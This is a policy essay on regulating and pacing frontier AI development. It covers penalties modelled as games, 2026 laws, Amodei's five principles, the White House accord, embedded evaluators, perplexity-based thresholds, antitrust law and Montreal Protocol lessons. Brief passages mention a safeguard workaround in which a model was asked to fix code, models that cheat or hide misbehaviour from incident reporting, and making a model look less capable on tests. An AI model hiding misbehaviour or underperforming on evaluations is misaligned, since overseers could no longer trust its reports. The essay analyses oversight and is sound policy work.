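Even a small penalty helps in the assurance game. Without one, a developer has to be more than 80% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. A penalty of 1 lowers that threshold to 40%.

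The general argument goes like this:

1. Restraint is expensive largely because rivals keep selling what one developer gives up.
2. A law can define the dangerous capability.
3. Regulators can detect violations.
4. The law covers every supplier that customers could switch to.
5. The expected penalty is larger than the gain from shipping.
6. So no developer gains by shipping, and none loses customers to a rival by holding back.

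Even if all of this is right, the law removes only part of the loss. Developers no longer lose customers to each other, but they all lose what customers would have paid for the capability. Users lose more than they would if one company held back, because they can't switch to a rival. In the earlier model of social cost, society's gain or loss was ten times as large when nobody could switch as when 90% of the use moved to rivals. Wrongly banning a capability for every developer therefore does far more damage than one company wrongly withholding it.

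### Defining the capability

The American government's June 2026 ban on foreign users of Claude Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to define a forbidden capability. Officials said someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #173*, the workaround was to ask Fable to fix some code. The model found the flaws to repair them, but an attacker could use the same flaws to break in. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could prevent this only by removing much of Fable's ability to program. A law against "finding exploitable flaws" would have the same problem. A ban on detailed help with biological weapons would be much easier to write, because few legitimate customers want such help.

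Lawmakers often use the computation used to train a model as a stand-in for its capabilities. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and models expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. As *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains, a developer could have claimed an exemption if it determined that its model couldn't cause massive harm.

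LawAI, a research group on law and AI, defends thresholds based on training computation by comparing them to speed limits, where choosing 65 miles per hour over 66 is also somewhat arbitrary. That is fair, but computation is a much looser guide to danger than speed is. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each unit of data, so Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion letters of DNA in its training data, took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is well below every threshold in current American or European law, although the model's developers were worried enough to remove viruses from the data.

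A law could instead freeze every company at its current level, let laggards catch up with the leader but go no further, or cap the number of chips each company may hold. *AI Breakout Time* (2026) lists these among the ways to define a pause. Chips are easier to count than capabilities, but a cap on chips would slow a company's work on medicine as much as its work on hacking.

### Detecting violations

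A regulator can test a released model by opening an account, but will find it much harder to learn what a company does with a model it hasn't released. Self-reported assessments may not help much. In his response to Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz says he doesn't know how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic already keeps one framework to satisfy California's law and a separate one of its own.

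Incident reports have a similar weakness, because a fall in reported incidents could mean that models are misbehaving less or that they are hiding it better. But *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on a federal bill, argues that reporting is especially valuable now because today's misaligned models still cheat openly.

Evaluators who work inside AI companies could see more than outside evaluators, but Dave Karpf doubts that voluntary arrangements of this kind would work. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observes that banks accept resident supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. A law could put the same pressure on AI companies. It wouldn't fully address his other worry, that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers around them will eventually apply for engineering jobs there.

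### Covering every supplier

Suppose a foreign developer outside the law's reach ships the capability. If A and B both hold back, each might get −1, the same as a developer that holds back while its rival ships. A high enough penalty would still make them comply, but each might have got 1 without the law, so both would have good reason to lobby against it.

A government can regulate some foreign suppliers. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that sell AI in the EU. This protects a European developer from losing its European customers to a foreign rival, but not from losing customers elsewhere. It also doesn't stop criminals from using foreign models illegally.

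Open-weight models are harder for a law to cover, because it can punish the company that first publishes the weights but can't recall the copies. Some supporters of open models object to any restriction on publishing them. Mowshowitz replies in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law can't both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks.

Rules that cover only one country's developers may still be worth having. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, though the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* is also more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones, but fairly pessimistic about both.

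### Whether the penalty exceeds the gain

If regulators catch a quarter of violations, the penalty in the game must be above 8 rather than 2. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation of its frontier law, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

Those fines punish a failure to publish or report something, so they only have to exceed what a company gains by not doing it. They would be far too small to deter a company from selling a capability that earns $100 million.

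The EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited AI practices. If a big company has a one in four chance of getting caught, the largest fine has an expected cost of 1.75% of turnover. With no other penalty, a capability that brought in more profit than that would still be worth selling illegally. Regulators can deter this better if they can also stop sales, because that removes the profit.

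### What the laws of 2026 require

The EU bans certain uses of AI, including social scoring, some kinds of manipulation, and reading employees' emotions at work. A company may still train a model that recognises emotions, as long as nobody sells or uses it for a forbidden purpose.

On 2 December 2026 the EU added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery of people who haven't consented. The ban applies to an output, and in practice it mostly requires add-on safeguards. A model that can draw naked bodies and real people can combine the two, so a developer that wants to keep both abilities has to block the combination.

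California's frontier law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, and Illinois's frontier law also relies on duties to assess, report or audit rather than a ban. The EU imposes such duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

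| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it does | Limits a capability itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU prohibited practices | In force | Bans certain uses | No |
| EU intimate imagery ban | In force from 2 December | Bans an output | Not directly |
| EU duties for large models | In force | Requires risk assessment and incident reports | No |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Passed | Require assessment, reporting or audits | No |
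| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Requires reports and creates an emergency shutdown power | Only in an emergency |
| Amodei's principles | Not yet a bill | Would block models whose safety lags behind their capability | Yes, conditionally |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Proposed | Would ban superintelligence | Yes |

None of the enacted laws in the table directly limits a capability. They can still encourage restraint, since a company that has to describe a danger in public may prefer not to create it. But a rival that files the same reports can keep selling the capability. CSIS finds that the most burdensome state proposals failed while more moderate ones became law.

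Federal proposals go further. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government shut down a model in an emergency, but its strongest powers apply only to catastrophic risks, defined as single incidents that cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Mowshowitz notes that enforcement would depend on one official at the Commerce Department. If that official took no interest, the states couldn't step in, because the bill would permanently override their laws. A Senate bill under negotiation would let the government block unsafe releases and let companies challenge those decisions in court, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), which cites Reuters.

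### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Amodei set out five principles for a federal law. They would apply only to frontier developers, the companies whose models are at or near the highest capability yet reached. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, gives a full account of the principles.

The first three measures would make companies easier to check. A developer would have to assess the risks when it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, not only when it releases one. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Independent evaluators would get roughly the same access as employees.

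If testing showed that a model posed an unacceptable risk, regulators could block its release, its training or its use inside the company, under what Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes as clear procedures. Power over internal use matters because a company could otherwise obey a ban on sales and still use a dangerous model to build the next one.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build better ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. A company that trained such a model every ten weeks would be without its newest one for 60 of every 70 days under a 60-day wait, compared with 14 under Anthropic's own trial.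 Under a 90-day wait, it would have trained the next model before its researchers could use the current one.

The fifth principle comes closest to a uniform prohibition. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He would let a qualified agency set the thresholds and proposes no specific values himself, so the hardest problem, defining the capability, remains unsolved.

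Some critics want a ban instead. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to prohibit superintelligence, responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would make clear that good safeguards cannot excuse a dangerous model, but a regulator would have to recognise such a model before anyone finished building it.

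### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies turn regulation to their own advantage. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of it. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman that they could slow down without a law because their companies had a duopoly on the most advanced AI. He said that demanding their preferred regulations first would look like blackmail.

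He is right that nothing stops a company from slowing down alone, but the prisoner's dilemma explains why it might still want a law. The duopoly was also doubtful by November. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and claimed that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

More specifically, Sacks objects to a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which he says treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. If costs are proportional to computation and a leading model costs $1 billion to train, the draft would cover models that cost $10 million. OhmyNews' *AI 속도조절론의 속내는 '인류 보호'가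 아닌 경쟁자 제거?* quotes him as saying that a startup that adapts an open-weight model of that size would presumably face the full set of rules.

This is a good objection to the draft, especially since Amodei says he wants to regulate only frontier companies. But it isn't a strong objection to regulation, because Congress could raise the threshold or add a revenue test, as California did for its heavier duties. Sacks himself wrote in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

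The draft also falls short of the November principles in ways unrelated to small firms. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The draft would override some state laws, whereas Amodei now says federal law should mostly set minimum standards that states can add to.

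Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wants, partly because the ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. He promised to revise the section on state laws. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied, because a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it would accept.

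Karpf makes the capture charge from the other political direction, arguing that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. This is fairly convincing for audits and embedded evaluators. Anthropic already has both, so a law would mainly add to its rivals' costs, much as a mandatory product standard does in Salop and Scheffman's work. The argument is less convincing for the waiting period. METR credited much of Anthropic's recent speed to help from its own AI, so a rule that kept new models out of research could slow Anthropic more than most developers. Congress should judge the provisions by their effects, whatever the motives behind them, and has good reason to get its estimates of those effects from someone other than Anthropic.

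### Small firms, foreign rivals and bad rules

Audits take a smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a startup's. Compliance costs of $5 million a year would be 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone, but half the annual revenue of a startup that earned $10 million. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues for liability instead, which makes a company pay for the harm its product does. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation, and says compliance shouldn't protect a careless company from lawsuits.

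Liability burdens small firms less, but it works badly for disasters that cost more than a company can pay. The alternative of exempting small firms from regulation is safe only if they can't supply the dangerous capability, but a small firm can download a powerful open-weight model that it could never afford to train.

Sacks also warns that a government approval process would take years and let China win. He calls it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, in remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). How much a delay matters depends on the American lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a law slowed American companies to two thirds of their speed while Chinese companies kept their pace, a six-month lead would last 18 months and a twelve-month lead three years. Amodei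 would try to make the lead last longer with controls on chip exports and on Chinese access to foreign data centres. Even so, American companies could follow such a law for only a limited time before losing their lead, unless China slowed down too.

Legislators may also get the rules wrong and then find them hard to change. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that early rules may be badly designed because nobody understands the risks well yet, but that a mature science could take decades to develop. He recommends starting with rough measures and revising them often. Lawfare warns that legal definitions of AI may not fit future models. This favours leaving thresholds to an agency that can update them, as Amodei suggests. But an agency that can change thresholds quickly could also abuse that power. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder,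 complained that Amodei had written pages on aligning AI but nothing on aligning the officials who would control it.

Without a statute, developers may still face regulation. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recall in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that in June the government used export controls against Anthropic and reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. It lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. LawAI objects that such powers weren't designed for AI and give the company no due process. Officials can also apply them unevenly, restricting one company's model while leaving a similar one on sale.

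### The Porter hypothesis

Regulation may cost companies less than they expect. In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter proposed that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to improvements that recover part of the cost of complying, and sometimes more than the full cost. This idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, assumes that companies overlook profitable changes until a rule makes them look. That is plausible given how slowly chemical companies adopted inherently safer design.

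One example that Porter and Claas van der Linde gave in 1995 comes from the phase-out of CFCs. The American company Raytheon used CFCs to clean circuit boards. Its scientists at first thought they couldn't eliminate the chemicals, but they eventually found a reusable cleaning agent that lowered operating costs and improved the average quality of the boards.

Examples like this have the same weakness as the published successes of inherent safety, because nobody collects the cases in which a rule only cost money. In 1995, Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied with government figures suggesting that American companies recovered only about 2% of what they spent on pollution control. Jaffe and Palmer found in 1997 that industries with higher compliance costs later spent more on research, but found no evidence that they produced more patents. Lanoie and colleagues surveyed about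 4,200 facilities in seven countries and reported in 2011 that regulation encouraged innovation, but that the gains didn't outweigh the costs. The evidence that rules prompt invention is fairly good, but the evidence that they pay for themselves is much weaker.

A limit on dangerous capabilities would probably have a similar effect, giving developers more reason to improve data filters and removable modules. But an AI developer's customers would lose the forbidden capability, whereas Raytheon's customers still got their circuit boards.

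The conditional limit in Amodei's fifth principle is more promising than a flat ban in this respect. Porter favoured rules that set a goal and let companies choose how to reach it. If developers could sell a capability once their safeguards met the standard, the first to find a cheap way to do so could sell it before its rivals.

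## Agreements between companies and between states

A law that limits every developer must pass a legislature, and foreign rivals may ignore it. Developers could also agree among themselves to hold back, and governments could agree on limits that none of them can impose alone. AI companies took several steps towards such agreements in 2026, but none requires a company to slow down.

### What an agreement adds to a promise

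When a developer promises to hold back, its rivals may not know exactly what it has promised, can't see whether it is keeping its word, and have no planned response if it isn't. An agreement can provide a shared measure, a way to check compliance and a consequence for a breach.

Whether an agreement needs penalties as well as checks depends on which game the developers are playing. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by shipping even if it is certain that its rival will hold back, so checks achieve nothing unless a breach brings a penalty. In the assurance game, a developer does better by holding back if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too, so a good check may be enough.

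Suppose a developer is 60% sure that its rival is holding back. An inspector who notices 75% of hidden breaches, and never raises a false alarm, visits the rival and finds nothing. The developer's confidence should then rise to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 86%

so it holds back too. If the inspector noticed only half of all breaches, a clean report would raise the developer's confidence to 75%, which isn't enough. The inspector needs no power to punish anyone, but has to notice more than 62.5% of breaches.

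At least one company has described its position as an assurance game. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company risks little by saying this while nobody can verify a slowdown, but if it is sincere, better verification could change what it does.

### The July letter and the White House accord

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published a one-sentence open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). More than 1,290 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Notebookcheck's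 *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

The signatories asked for a way to verify a slowdown but didn't commit their employers to anything. Verification is a sensible first step if the companies mainly lack assurance that their rivals would slow down too. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold all of them to the same rules at the same time.

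The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. OpenAI's president signed it, along with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process.

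Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). A company with weak controls that work as designed could therefore pass. The accord also has no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The only response to a problem is that the company should fix it. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

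The accord does almost nothing to restrain capabilities, since a signatory could sell any capability to anyone and still comply. It may be more useful as a starting point, because the companies promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and those meetings could eventually produce a shared measure.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September essay treats embedded evaluators as the main way to verify any slowdown. These are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has partly adopted this approach. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of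 the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing the redacted content.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic had since become more flexible. In his thezvi newsletter, Mowshowitz blames the limited access partly on the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property, a wish that even a company with good intentions has.

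Evaluators' independence is another weak point. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But it directly pays its first named embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, which was already its business partner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators opposed such commercial ties. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that one of METR's funders was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. A rival might reasonably want an evaluator with fewer connections to Anthropic, though these connections don't show that METR's findings are biased.

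Evaluators who check a pacing agreement would also need information that companies are especially reluctant to share. Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets. When METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, in a project separate from the embedded team, the company heavily redacted the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speedup could help others go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

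That is a fair reason to keep details from the public, but evaluators could check a slowdown by reading the training records and telling rivals only whether the company had stayed within the agreed limit. The rivals would have to trust the evaluators, and the evaluators would need similar access at every company in the agreement.

### Thresholds based on perplexity

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Developers would share a measure of capability based mainly on perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call their closest approximation of a model's IQ, and partly on other tests.

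Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next in a passage, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

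Raw perplexities aren't comparable across companies, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models give the same 1,000-character passage the same total probability, 2⁻⁸⁰⁰, but one divides it into 200 tokens and the other into 250. The first has a perplexity of 2⁴, or 16, and the second 2³·², or about 9.2, although they predict the passage equally well. Companies can fix this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, which gives both models 0.8 bits per character.

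Choosing the passage is harder, because a model may have memorized text it saw in training. A neutral body would therefore have to keep the passage secret. Its subject also matters, because a model whose developer neglected poetry and history could score badly on a general test and still be excellent at hacking.

Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model useful or dangerous. Human feedback, for example, made GPT-3 much better at following instructions without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Extra thinking time and access to tools can also make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. The other tests OpenAI includes are therefore essential, but the parties would have to agree on how to run each one.

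A limit also reverses the usual incentive to cheat on capability tests, because a company close to a threshold would want its model to look less capable. It could easily do this by making the model spread its predictions more evenly, then undoing the change after the test. The checker would therefore have to test the model the company actually uses, which requires the kind of access METR has at Anthropic.

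OpenAI has published its own perplexity scores over time, even though it considers them commercially sensitive. It wants the conditions for passing the first threshold in its proposal to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach.

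### When holding back together looks like a cartel

In the United States, rival companies that agree to slow AI development may be violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. According to Lawfare, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Lawfare considers a coordinated pause a hard case. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that such a pact could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

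Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements, because a cartel could use safety as an excuse to cut spending. Suppose three companies each spend $10 billion a year on a race that leaves their market shares unchanged. If they agree to spend half as much, each saves $5 billion, whether or not their models are dangerous. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, and compared them to digging a moat against challengers (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*).

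Companies can't count on safety as a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an American engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was harmful.

OpenAI said in September that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no exemption. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. These positions are compatible because, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the September talks appear to have been about cooperating on safety, not slowing down.

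The existing legal routes mostly help companies share information. A 2014 policy statement reassured companies that they could exchange technical details of cyber threats, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says it doesn't necessarily settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. By September it had reportedly become part of the annual defence bill. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the legal risk of joint research, gives only partial protection to an agreement on the pace of development.

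A business review letter may be the most promising existing route to a slowdown. Companies describe their plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it intends to object. According to ProMarket, the department issued several of these letters to medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A letter makes a government lawsuit much less likely but doesn't rule one out, and private parties could still sue.

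Companies also lack general guidance, because the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The Justice Department and the FTC were collecting public comments on new guidelines until 21 May, according to the department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026).

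Companies could make a pact look less like a cartel by limiting it to specific dangers, letting newcomers join and having evaluators handle the sensitive information. Mondaq's article also advises them to keep making decisions independently, which is hard to do under an agreement meant to stop each company from deciding alone to ship. A law that imposed the same limit would avoid the problem, because companies could obey it without agreeing on anything with each other.

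### How the Montreal Protocol held together

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best example of countries agreeing to give up a valuable and dangerous product. Its negotiators first needed a common unit for several CFCs. They weighted each chemical by how much it damages ozone, so 100 tonnes of CFC-11 counted as 100 and 100 tonnes of CFC-113 as 80. The protocol defined a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports.

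Countries first had to freeze consumption of the chemicals at its 1986 level, then cut it by 20%, and finally by 50%. Members could later vote to speed up the cuts without ratifying a new treaty. Developing countries that used little of them had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 governments also created a fund to help developing countries pay for the switch. It had $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined, which they did in 1991 and 1992.

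The treaty would take effect only after at least 11 countries, representing two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Members then had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later restrictions covered exports and some products containing CFCs.

The trade limits and the entry condition work together. Suppose complying costs a country 10, and losing all its trade in these goods would cost it 30. If members make up a share *x* of the market, staying out costs 30*x*, so joining is better once *x* exceeds one third. At two thirds, staying out costs 20, twice as much as complying. Without the trade limits, staying out would cost nothing, and each country would prefer to let the others make the cuts. The trade limits turn this prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and the entry condition assures each country that it won't be bound until enough others are.

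### What carries over to AI

| Feature | In the Montreal Protocol | In an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tonnes, weighted by damage | Chips are countable, but capabilities are not |
| Entry condition | Two thirds of world consumption | Could require all the leading developers to sign |
| Schedule | Limits tighten on set dates | Limits loosen as safeguards improve |
| Trade limits | Apply to countries that stay out | Could cover chips and data centres, but not copied weights |
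| Funding | Pays for substitutes | Could pay for safeguards and security |
| Outside check | Air samples | Evaluators, if companies admit them |

The entry condition carries over best to AI. A developer could sign a pact that took effect only once its main rivals had signed, so it would never have to hold back alone. The main difficulty is deciding which rivals to include. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and few others could build the plants. AI also has only a few leading companies, but their rivals can catch up within months, so the list of necessary signatories could soon be out of date.

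Trade limits would work for advanced chips, which are physical goods made by very few manufacturers. They would do little about open-weight models, because anyone can copy the weights without importing anything.

Cheating on an AI agreement is also more dangerous than cheating on the Montreal Protocol. CFCs from an illegal plant destroy ozone for decades, but a few months of production add little to the total, and the gas can be detected in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years despite the ban. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. A secret training run leaves no such trace, and a few months of cheating could produce a model that the cheater could keep permanently. An AI agreement would therefore need much faster detection.

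### Washington and Beijing

Governments are still far from a treaty like this. After President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November. Amodei welcomed the channel in his second essay. The channel could keep an accident from turning into a crisis, but neither it nor the dialogue limits what either country may build. The UK has proposed a compact among the G20, which includes both countries. G20 declarations need consensus and aren't legally binding, so such a compact could give governments some assurance, but breaches would be hard to punish.

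Neither side has shown much enthusiasm for slowing down. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits gave countries a reason to join because the limits no longer applied to them once they did. Chip controls give China no such reason if they continue whatever it does, though they may preserve the American lead.

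The United States could offer to relax its chip export controls if China accepted limits and inspections. But the chips would also help Chinese companies catch up, and the companies would keep them even if China later broke the agreement. Offering defensive security tools or help with safeguards would be safer, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund paid for substitutes for CFCs. That would probably not be enough for China, because it would be giving up a chance to lead in AI, whereas a country that gave up CFCs could still make refrigerators.
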